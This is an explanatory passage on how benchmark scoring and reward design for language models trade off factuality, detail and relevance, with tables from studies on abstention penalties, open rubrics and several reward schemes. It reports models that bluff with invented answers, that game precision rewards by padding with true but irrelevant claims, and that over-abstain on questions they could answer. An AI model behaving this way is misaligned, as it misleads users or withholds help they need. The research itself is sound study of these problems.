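Examiners have long discouraged guessing by deducting points for errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error minus L, a test-taker whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect

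p − L × (1 − p)

points for giving it. This is above zero, the score for abstaining, when p × (1 + L) > L, or

p > t, where t = L / (1 + L)

The threshold t is the break-even confidence. Kalai and colleagues use four penalties in their experiments.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
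| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Someone who is 80% sure should therefore answer at the first three penalties and abstain at the last. An examiner can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −L again, so the best choice is the same. When L is 3, an abstention earns 0.75 points.

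Metrics for long answers also have a break-even confidence. For an answer with S supported claims out of T, F1@K simplifies to 2S / (T + K) as long as S is no more than K. While S is below K, adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's probability of being supported is above S / (T + K), which is half of the current F1@K. The short, safe Answer A in the earlier example scored 0.60 with K at 20, so adding any claim with a confidence above 0.30 would raise its expected score. Because F1@K cannot exceed 1, this break-even confidence is never higher than 0.5, and adding a claim that is more likely to be unsupported than supported can still raise the expected score. For precision alone, the break-even confidence is the answer's current precision.

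The harmonic mean that Wei and colleagues describe for SimpleQA works the same way as F1@K. GPT-4o scored 38.4 on this measure, so any further guess with more than a 19% chance of being right would have raised its expected score.

### What popular benchmarks reward

To find out how common right-or-wrong grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards, mostly as these stood in June 2025. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing tests, three of which they share. The other two leaderboards are SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level questions. Nine of the ten benchmarks give essentially no credit for "I don't know". These nine include multiple-choice exams such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA, mathematics problems, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows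 instructions such as avoiding commas.

The exception is WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a reply judged fair despite factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score below an answer with invented details. Kalai and colleagues add that language models used as graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics, which also rewards bluffing.

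Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. This does not measure false statements directly. A model that states 0% confidence in every answer gets a perfect calibration score if all its answers are wrong and the worst possible score if they are all right.

In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) finds the same pattern in four older benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. A random guess on the first two is right a quarter of the time, and abstaining never earns points.

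Results on SimpleQA show how much an accuracy score can leave out. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on it, first with the questions alone and then with an instruction never to abstain because errors carried no penalty.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
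| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but it makes almost four times as many errors. A penalty of just 0.09 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy on the plain questions came from caution and not from knowing less. Most of that caution was justified, because the instruction to guess turned about 62% of its replies from abstentions into answers, and only about one in eleven of these, in net terms, was right.

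### Stating the penalty in the question

Benchmarks that penalise errors have usually applied the penalty only when computing the score, so the model has no information about how cautious to be. Kalai and colleagues propose what they call open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the question itself. The instruction can specify either a 3-point deduction for an error or 75% credit for an abstention. If there is no penalty, the instruction is to give a best guess. A model could then guess only when guessing is harmless and otherwise abstain, and a developer would no longer have to choose between a cautious model and a good score. Kalai and colleagues want to apply open rubrics to the main benchmarks, because a few specialised tests of false statements have little influence alongside many that reward guessing.

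They tested the idea in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all the SimpleQA questions. (The notes to the published code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) They wanted to see whether a benchmark would favour or discourage a simple method for reducing errors, in which the model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first one. If not, it says "I don't know".

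Each model answered with and without this mitigation, both under a hidden rubric, where it saw only the question, and under open rubrics with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Answers under the hidden rubric can't depend on the penalty, so the same set was scored at all four penalties. Abstaining is pointless when the penalty is 0, so the open rubric with that penalty used a different mitigation, in which the model compared its two answers and gave the better one.

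The table shows the results first without the mitigation and then with it. The share of wrong answers is the score at penalty 0 minus the score at penalty 1, so it may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

| Model | Wrong answers, hidden | Score, hidden, L = 0 | Score, hidden, L = 1 | Score, open, L = 0 | Score, open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
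| GPT-5 | 44% → 14% | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 20% | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under the hidden rubric, the mitigation removed about two thirds of the errors of the first three models and a third of Claude's. It also withheld some correct answers, which lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points. But the risk, the share of given answers that were wrong, fell from about 28% to 13% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 45% to 37% for Claude Opus 4.5. Disagreement between two answers is therefore a useful sign of error. On a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy, all four models would still score lower with the mitigation.

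With open rubrics, the mitigation raised every model's score at every penalty. Open rubrics explain only part of this result. The hidden scores at L = 1 show that penalising errors favours the mitigation even when the model doesn't know about the penalty. Open rubrics add a gain at L = 0, where the mitigation wins by choosing the better of two answers rather than by abstaining. Knowing the penalty also helped the models without the mitigation. At L = 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

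At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the mitigation, even though the question stated the penalty. A model that abstained on everything would have scored higher. By the break-even rule, each model got fewer than 75% of its attempts right at the 75% threshold and fewer than 90% at the 90% threshold. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception, but not nearly enough to break even.

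### Whether benchmarks shape training

The experiment shows what a benchmark would reward, but not that any developer rejected a cautious model because of its score. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers effectively optimise scores throughout a model's development, when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. This is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure it.

Kalai and colleagues' own data suggest that developers can resist the incentive to guess. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA, and OpenAI's summary of their work used a version of GPT-5-mini as an example of better behaviour. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the plain questions, while Gemini 3 Pro abstained on only about 1%. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's launch post for Gemini 3 as their example of SimpleQA accuracy being used as a headline figure.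 This fits their account, but a handful of models from different companies can't show whether emphasising accuracy leads developers to train models that guess, or having such models leads developers to emphasise accuracy.

Ravikumar separates two ways a benchmark can affect models. It can influence which finished models a company releases, or it can serve as training material, in which case its scoring rule becomes a reward. The evidence is better for the second. Ravikumar cites a 2026 study by Yin and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, made models more likely to call software tools they did not have. The training involved no tools, and Ravikumar attributes the result to the models learning to always produce an answer. But the study concerns a reward used in training, so it is weak evidence about the influence of public leaderboards.

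Scoring is also unlikely to be the only cause of false statements. The survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists it as one of four causes, along with theoretical limits, flawed or incomplete data, and the randomness that makes a model's writing varied. The minimum error rate after pretraining arises before anyone grades the model. Better scoring could only encourage a model to abstain when it lacks a fact.

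### What a stated penalty tests

To do well under an open rubric, a model has to interpret the rubric as allowing it to abstain, estimate how likely its answer is to be right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. A reader can't tell from a negative score which of these steps failed. The model may be overconfident, or it may have a good estimate but fail to follow the instruction.

The wording of the question can affect how often a model abstains more than the penalty does. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of small open models. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% hardly changed the rate. High abstention under an open rubric is therefore weak evidence that a model is weighing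 its confidence against the penalty. This is a reason to test several penalties, as Kalai and colleagues do, and to check whether the same model's answers change with them.

Kalai and colleagues concede that hidden rubrics are more realistic in one respect, since people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model that behaves well when told the exact penalty may still misjudge how much an error would matter in an ordinary conversation. They suggest that hidden rubrics with penalties suited to the context could test this, although it would be difficult to decide how harmful each error is.

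### Choosing a penalty

How much harm an error does depends on how the answer is used. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator, and that overstating an elevator's limit is worse than a small mistake in a study aid. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but gives no numerical values for these outcomes.

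The choice of penalty can change which model looks best. In the hidden-rubric results without mitigation, Claude Opus 4.5 comes last of the four models with no penalty for errors and second with a 1-point penalty. Neither ranking is more correct in general. Open rubrics still require a choice of penalty, but they make it visible, and reporting scores at several penalties lets readers use the one that suits their purpose.

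A single penalty per error also doesn't account for useful answers that are hedged or partial, such as saying "I would guess", giving a decade instead of a year, or answering only the part of the question the model knows. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three grades don't capture such hedging. Ravikumar limits a similar proposal to questions with discrete answers and leaves open how to score long answers. The scheme also doesn't cover irrelevant content, because it grades only whether the answer is right.

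Some evaluations have started to penalise errors, usually at L = 1. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports a "net score" that gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 1 for an error. AA-Omniscience uses the same penalty, and Ravikumar notes that only three of its 36 models scored above zero. This penalty is mild, because a model still gains on average from any answer that is more likely right than wrong. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) adapts twelve existing benchmarks to a score that accounts for abstention, and on half of them, all six tested models score below zero.

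Wider adoption has been slow. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Google's collection of factuality tests, still ranks models by their average accuracy, with Gemini 3 Pro first at 68.8%. In September 2026, Ravikumar said that the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards give no reward for declining to answer.

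## The view that a better reward can improve all three at once

Training on a reward strengthens whatever the reward measures and often weakens what it leaves out. A reward for precision alone favours short answers, and a reward for precision and detail favours padded ones. Some researchers conclude that incomplete rewards cause much of the trade-off seen in practice, and that a reward covering factuality, informativeness and relevance together could improve all three.

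This is compatible with a minimum error rate, because an ordinary model may be well below its trade-off curve. Such a model can become more factual and more informative at once without learning new facts, by dropping claims that are doubtful given what it has learned and adding facts it has learned but rarely includes.

### A reward with three parts

Chen and colleagues, most of them at Meta, designed a reward along these lines in 2025. Their model writes out its reasoning and then gives an answer, and only the answer counts towards the score. VeriScore splits the answer into T claims, of which F are supported. The reward is

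F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × J

J is 1 if a judge (another language model) prefers the answer to the original model's answer to the same question, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. A reply in the wrong format scores −1.

The term F / (T + 1) is precision with 1 added to the denominator, so that an answer without claims doesn't cause a division by zero. It discourages false claims, but a model can avoid those by making fewer claims, because writing one true claim is much easier than writing fifty without a mistake. The detail term, log(1 + F), is meant to counter this. It grows with the number of supported claims, but ever more slowly, so going from 9 to 49 adds only as much as going from 1 to 9.

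Neither of these terms depends on what the claims are about, so the answer about Leon Wildes that turned into a survey of immigration law would score well on both. The judge compares the two answers for quality and relevance, and an answer that hardly mentions Wildes should lose to one that discusses him.

The weights matter a great deal, as answers A, B and C from the F1@20 example show. A has 9 supported claims of 10, B has 28 of 40, and C has 36 of 40, half of them irrelevant. Suppose the judge prefers A and B, but not C, to the reference, and that log is the natural logarithm.

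| Answer | F / (T + 1) | log(1 + F) | J | Reward, λ = 0, μ = 0 | Reward, λ = 0, μ = 0.1 | Reward, λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 2.30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 1.15 |
| B | 0.68 | 3.37 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| C | 0.88 | 3.61 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.24 |

When the reward measures only precision, the half-irrelevant answer C ranks first. A relevance weight of 0.1 is enough to put A ahead of C. Adding a detail weight of 0.1 puts C back on top, because its many supported claims now raise its reward by more than the judge's verdict lowers it. The detail term also encourages doubtful claims. If the judge's verdict stays the same, adding one claim to A raises its expected reward at λ = 0 only if the claim is more than 82% likely to be supported. At λ = 0.1, that threshold falls to 73%.

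### What training with this reward achieved

Online training needs a reward for every answer the model writes, and VeriScore took about two minutes to score each one. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and had another model write 7,000 questions that call for factual answers. Llama wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 questions, and they used supervised fine-tuning to train it on the most precise answer to each. They then trained it on the remaining questions using GRPO with the new reward.

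For comparison, they also trained the fine-tuned model with DPO on about 3,700 pairs of answers that differed in precision. The answers in each pair had to be within about 10% of each other in length, so that DPO would not just teach the model to be brief.

The tests used six benchmarks for long answers, including biographies, questions from real users and a set on which leading models had reached only about 40% precision. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. All figures are averages over the six benchmarks.

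| Model | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| After fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| After fine-tuning and DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| After fine-tuning and GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Fine-tuning alone raises precision but produces a quarter fewer supported claims, which is the familiar trade-off. DPO recovers the detail and reaches almost the same precision as GRPO, but GPT-4o preferred its answers to the original model's in little more than a third of comparisons. Only the GRPO model outperforms the original on every measure.

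Results on some benchmarks differed from the averages. On the hardest benchmark, GRPO raised precision from 22.2% to 54.8% and supported claims from 7.8 to 20.2, but the win rate was 47.1%. On two others, the number of supported claims hardly changed. Chen and colleagues used different models as judge and fact-checker in training and in testing, so the model is less likely to have merely learned the quirks of one of them. However, no human checked the results. When Amatya and colleagues re-ran the method with a tenth of the published training, they did not reproduce the gains.

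Chen and colleagues also did not use the full reward to train the GRPO model in the table. They set μ = 0.1 and λ = 0, which switches off the detail term. The model's answers still became more detailed, perhaps partly because of the precision term. As Amatya and colleagues point out, F / (T + 1) rises with the number of claims even if precision stays the same. If every claim is supported, an answer with ten claims scores 0.91 and one with fifty scores 0.98.

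### Relevance is the quality that gets lost

To find out what each term contributes, Chen and colleagues trained the model with five versions of the reward.

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
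| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0 but lowered the win rate to 43.5%. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower win rate to facts that were less relevant to the question.

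Adding a small reward for detail increased supported claims to 38.3 and also gave the highest precision of any version, 74.5%. But these answers had the lowest win rate, 36.9%, when GPT-4o judged them. Chen and colleagues found that the model had added general statements that were true but beside the point. Such statements are easy to get right, so they raise both precision and detail.

Replacing the detail term with the relevance term lowered precision by 6.4 points, reduced the number of supported claims by about nine, and raised the win rate to 54.4%. With all three terms and the small detail weight, the model made about four more supported claims than with precision and relevance alone, and its precision was one point lower. It still won 51.8% of comparisons. At the larger detail weight, it made 44.2 supported claims, 88% more than the original model, but its win rate dropped to 45.7%.

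All five versions beat the original model on both precision and supported claims, but three have a win rate below 50%. A developer who looked only at precision and detail, or at a score such as F1@K that combines them, would favour versions that GPT-4o judged worse than the original model. A trade-off remains even among the versions that include relevance. Giving more weight to detail increases the amount of correct content but reduces relevance, with hardly any loss of precision.

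The win rate is an imperfect measure of relevance because the judge's preference also depends on how complete and well organised an answer is. The claim that the reward improves relevance therefore depends partly on Chen and colleagues' reading of the answers.

The same table helps to explain DPO's poor win rate. DPO's training pairs reflected only precision, so the fair comparison is with GRPO trained on precision alone. That version of GRPO had a win rate of 43.5%, compared with 37.8% for DPO. Adding the relevance term raised GRPO's win rate by another 11 points, so most of the gap between DPO and the final model seems to come from what the reward measured rather than the training method.

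### Listing what an answer should contain

A judge's overall preference says little about what is missing from an answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, replaced it in large part with a checklist for each question. Two language models wrote lists of the points that a good answer must or may cover, and a third merged them. The best-balanced reward was

0.5 × G + 0.4 × C + 0.1 × J

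where G is 1 if no sentence in the answer is unsupported and 0 otherwise, C is the coverage of the checklist, and J is again a preference over a reference answer. They compared it with an adaptation of Chen and colleagues' reward, which had G in place of the precision term, and trained two small open models with each.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B: answers fully supported | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: answers fully supported | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences |
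|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
| Support, detail, preference | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 49.6% | 22.3% | 8.9 |
| Support, checklist, preference | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 |

Here, rewarding support alone made the answers cover less. An answer loses all of G if one sentence is unsupported, so each extra sentence is a risk. In early runs the DeepSeek model's answers shrank so quickly that Wang and colleagues added a penalty for very short ones. Detail and preference terms did little to restore coverage in that model, but the checklist restored it. The reward that combined support, checklist and preference improved both support and coverage in both models, though support was lower than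 with stricter rewards.

Rewarding support alone also hurt performance on tasks with hardly any facts to check. On creative-writing prompts, it lowered Qwen3-4B's win rate against a fixed opponent from 20.8% to 10.8%, while the mixed reward raised it to 29.2%. None of the rewards could make up for missing knowledge, however. When Qwen3-4B wrote biographies from memory, fewer than 1% of its answers were free of unsupported sentences, whichever reward was used in training.

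A checklist can also be an incomplete reward. In *Eat Your Precision* (2026), Ryu, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with a reward only for checklist coverage. Coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but the answers became nearly four times as long, and the share of sentences that were both correct and necessary fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. The judge, GPT-5.4, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in only 3.1% of comparisons.

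Their alternative, FORK, builds relevance into precision. A sentence counts only if it is correct and necessary, and the checklist determines what is necessary. Each point on the checklist is worth one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that address it, so if five sentences make the same point, each gets a fifth. A sentence whose total credit falls below a threshold counts against the answer even if it is true. The reward is the harmonic mean of this precision and checklist coverage, much like the score in the F1@20 example when filler claims are treated strictly.

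With FORK, coverage rose to 32.5%, almost as much as with the coverage reward, and precision in this stricter sense rose to 53.2%. The win rate was 68.0%. Adding two general items to the checklist, that every part of the answer must be necessary and every claim correct, had left the win rate at only 4.3%, so FORK's sentence-by-sentence judging mattered. The judge rated FORK's answers about as factually correct as the original model's, so these results are better evidence of gains in informativeness and relevance than in factuality.

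### Rewarding a model for stating what it knows

Models often leave out facts that they could have stated correctly. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents KLCF, a framework meant to bring these facts into the answer while keeping out claims that go beyond the model's knowledge. KLCF derives its reward from the model itself.

Before training, the original model answers each question eight times, at a high temperature so the answers vary. Another model splits the answers into claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and minor details, become the checklist for that question. A small model is also trained on the supported and refuted claims to estimate how likely a claim is to be true.

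The reward then combines three scores:

- Recall is the share of the checklist that the answer states correctly.
- Precision is the share of checklist items stated correctly out of those that the answer either states correctly or contradicts.
- Truthfulness is the average score that the small model gives to all claims in the answer, including those that aren't on the checklist.

KLCF also includes a small reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length. None of this requires a web search during training. After 20 hours of preparation, KLCF took 2 seconds to score an answer with the steps running in parallel, compared with about 11 seconds for FActScore or VeriScore.

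Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with different weights. The table gives recall at 32 and precision on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, and win rates against the original model on two other benchmarks.

| Weights for recall, precision, truthfulness | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | Win rate, LongFact | Win rate, Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.661 | 0.435 | – | – |
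| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.434 | 0.679 | 49.2% | 22.9% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% | 15.3% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone gives the most precise answers, but recall falls by almost half and the judge usually prefers the original model. Rewarding the checklist scores alone leaves precision slightly lower than the original model's. Combining the scores with weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 improves both recall and precision over the original model. A reward based only on FActScore does worse on LongWiki, where it raises precision to 0.473 but lowers recall to 0.532.

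The high win rates call for some caution because the original model had only been pretrained and was prompted with ten examples. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct is a fairer comparison because it had already been trained to answer questions. Starting from that model, KLCF raised recall at 64 on LongFact from 0.412 to 0.686 and precision from 0.788 to 0.808, and the trained model won 97.6% of comparisons against it. Nearly all of the improvement is in informativeness, as one would expect if the instruction-tuned model's answers had left out many facts it could have given correctly.

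KLCF has no separate term for relevance. An irrelevant fact is unlikely to be on the checklist, but if it is safely true it still raises the average truthfulness, so the method relies on the length penalty and the small quality reward to discourage filler. KLCF also cannot teach the model anything new, which Li and colleagues describe as a deliberate choice. They acknowledge that errors in the original model's knowledge could carry over, although the check against Wikipedia should catch some of them.

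### An all-or-nothing reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one at Meta, takes the opposite approach and simplifies the reward. Its Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR) scores an answer 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 if it finds any. It doesn't split the answer into claims or give partial credit, so the model being trained can't raise its score by adding true statements around an error.

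Checking for contradictions is more lenient than checking for support, because search results often neither support nor contradict a claim. Such claims lower a VeriScore reward but do not lower a Binary RAR reward.

On its own, this reward would be seriously incomplete. "I don't know" and a single safe sentence both earn 1. Longer answers are also at a disadvantage. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with 10 claims earns the reward 60% of the time, and one with 40 claims earns it 13% of the time.

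The second part of the training objective, the KL penalty, preserves the original model's informativeness and relevance, which the reward doesn't measure. The penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the original model. The ideal solution under such a penalty multiplies the probability of every error-free answer to a question by the same factor, so a full error-free answer and a thin one stay as likely relative to each other as they were before training.

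When Chen, Asai and colleagues set the penalty too low, the model earned the reward by giving very short, uninformative answers, but a stronger penalty prevented this.

They tested the method on Qwen3-8B. In the table, the hallucination rate is the share of claims in long answers that the evidence did not support, averaged over two benchmarks. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model judge prefers the tested model's answers to general requests over a reference model's, with an adjustment for length.

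| Training | Hallucination rate | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 53.0 |
| Online training, VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Online training, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 53.9 |

In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model therefore made about 16 fewer unsupported claims per answer. Factuality improved greatly while informativeness stayed almost constant, whereas the Meta team's GRPO model became more informative. On short questions, the reward also led the model to abstain much more often.

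Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute the drop in AlpacaEval scores under the VeriScore reward to its continuous scale, which a model can exploit by adding irrelevant facts or trivially true generalities. But this version of the VeriScore reward had no relevance term, and the Meta team had seen the same problem when they left the relevance term out of their own reward. The comparison doesn't show that an all-or-nothing reward is better than a continuous one that includes relevance.

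Further experiments suggest that the details of the reward matter. Turning VeriScore into a yes-or-no score with a cutoff at 0.5 still made the answers less useful. Rewarding the percentage of claims that the evidence did not contradict also made them less useful, because the model drifted towards statements that were correct but less relevant.

How much either reward helps also depends on the model. *Only Say What You Know* compares the two on five long-answer benchmarks. For Llama-3.1-8B, average F1@K rose from 61.5 to 68.0 with the VeriScore reward and to 68.1 with Binary RAR. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 65.6 to 65.2 with VeriScore and rose to 65.8 with Binary RAR, and for Qwen3-4B both rewards lowered it slightly. Since F1@K ignores relevance, these figures aren't evidence for or against the difference on AlpacaEval.

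### Preferring the more informative of two correct answers

Short answers can also be correct but uninformative. A model asked where Barack Obama was born may say "the United States" even though it could have named Honolulu or the hospital. *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) proposes a remedy called informativeness alignment. It requires questions whose correct answers can be sorted into levels of informativeness, with level 1 the most informative. A correct answer at level j scores 1/√j, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1.

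In the Obama example, the hospital with its full location is at level 1, Honolulu at level 2 and the United States at level 3, so the rewards are 1, 0.71 and 0.58. Suppose a model is certain of the country, and its best guess at the hospital has a probability p of being right. Naming the hospital has an expected reward of p − (1 − p), which exceeds 0.58 only if p is above 79%. The expected reward is therefore higher for the more specific answer when the model is fairly sure of it, and for the safe, vague one otherwise.

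Cohen and colleagues trained on 3,000 questions, whose answers had an average of about nine levels of informativeness. Many questions asked for lists, such as the awards Obama has received, where naming more correct items puts an answer at a higher level. They first trained the model on an answer one level more informative than its own if its own was correct, and on "I don't know" if it was wrong. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer answers with a higher reward.

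On questions similar to those in training, Llama-3.1-8B became more informative, and its factuality held steady or improved. On questions with answers of varying detail, its informativeness score rose from 53.4 to 64.2 and its accuracy from 61.1% to 74.8%. On one set of list questions, it found 17.4% of the correct items, up from 8.9%, while the share of its listed items that were correct stayed at about 22%.

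The results on other questions are less favourable. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, the share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 53.5% to 70.1%, but accuracy over all questions fell from 53.5% to 47.2%. The model abstained on about a third of the questions, including some it used to get right. Accuracy also fell on the other four general benchmarks, by 3 to 9 percentage points. A person who asks one of these questions is now less likely to get a correct answer, although Cohen and colleagues write that accuracy and informativeness can improve without a trade-off.

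Of 200 errors the model made after training, 84% were on questions the original model had also answered incorrectly, which suggests missing knowledge. In another 13%, the answers were markedly longer than the original model's, and Cohen and colleagues suspect that training had taught the model to treat longer answers as more informative.

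## The view that the user should set the balance

With the rewards in the previous section, whoever trains the model sets one balance between detail and caution for everybody, from a novelist brainstorming plots to a doctor writing a leaflet for patients. A false suggestion does the novelist almost no harm, but a false statement about a drug can injure somebody. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, therefore propose making factuality a setting that people could turn up for medical or legal questions and down for tutoring or creative writing.

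Such a setting suits long answers because the model can leave out some claims and still give an answer. A higher setting removes more low-confidence claims, which moves the answer along the trade-off curve. But a request for "80% factuality" is ambiguous. The ten claims from the earlier example, with confidences from 0.99 down to 0.2, can illustrate this if we assume that each is true or false independently.

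| What has to reach 80% | Claims kept |
|---|---|
| The expected precision of the answer | 8 |
| The confidence of every single claim | 5 |
| The probability that the answer contains no false claim | 4 |

An answer can meet a minimum precision by including enough safe claims to offset doubtful ones. This doesn't work when the requirement is a minimum probability that the whole answer is error-free, which also gets harder to meet as the answer gets longer.

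### Deleting claims with a statistical guarantee

The idea of filtering an answer to a chosen standard goes back to Mohri and Hashimoto (2024). *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* describes a method for controlling the probability that an answer contains no false claim. The method borrows from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses checked examples, in this case answers to n questions, to set a cutoff with a known failure rate.

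1. The model answers each question. A language model splits the answers into claims and gives every claim a score, and people check which claims are true.
2. For each question, find the lowest cutoff that would delete every false claim. It lies just above the score of the highest-scoring false claim.
3. Sort these n cutoffs from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable rate of failure.
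4. When the model answers a new question, delete every claim that scores below this cutoff and have a language model join up the rest.

The shortened answer then has a probability of at least 1 − α of containing no false claims. If joining the claims adds and removes nothing, this probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the method does not delete far more than necessary given the scores it uses.

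Suppose there are 99 checked questions and α is 0.2, so the method takes the 80th-lowest cutoff. A new question also has a lowest cutoff that would delete all of its false claims. If the question comes from the same source as the checked ones, that cutoff is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when all the cutoffs are ranked from lowest to highest. It has an 80% chance of being in the first 80, in which case the chosen cutoff is high enough.

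The guarantee would hold even with random scores, but the cutoff would have to be so high that almost no claims remained, and an empty answer counts as free of false claims. Better scores therefore leave more of the answer. The best scores that Mohri and Hashimoto tried came from sampling five more answers to the same question and counting how many of them supported the claim.

They tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three collections and checked the claims by hand. Only about a quarter of GPT-4's biographies were free of false claims. Deleting roughly half of all claims raised that share to about 80%. For questions people had typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers without false claims by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, deleting a tenth produced a similar gain.

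A biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his date of birth and a claim about award nominations, but kept his newspaper career, books and teaching. An answer about the athlete Luis Guillermo Rivera lost everything, so the user would have received only an apology for the uncertainty and a suggestion to try a search engine.

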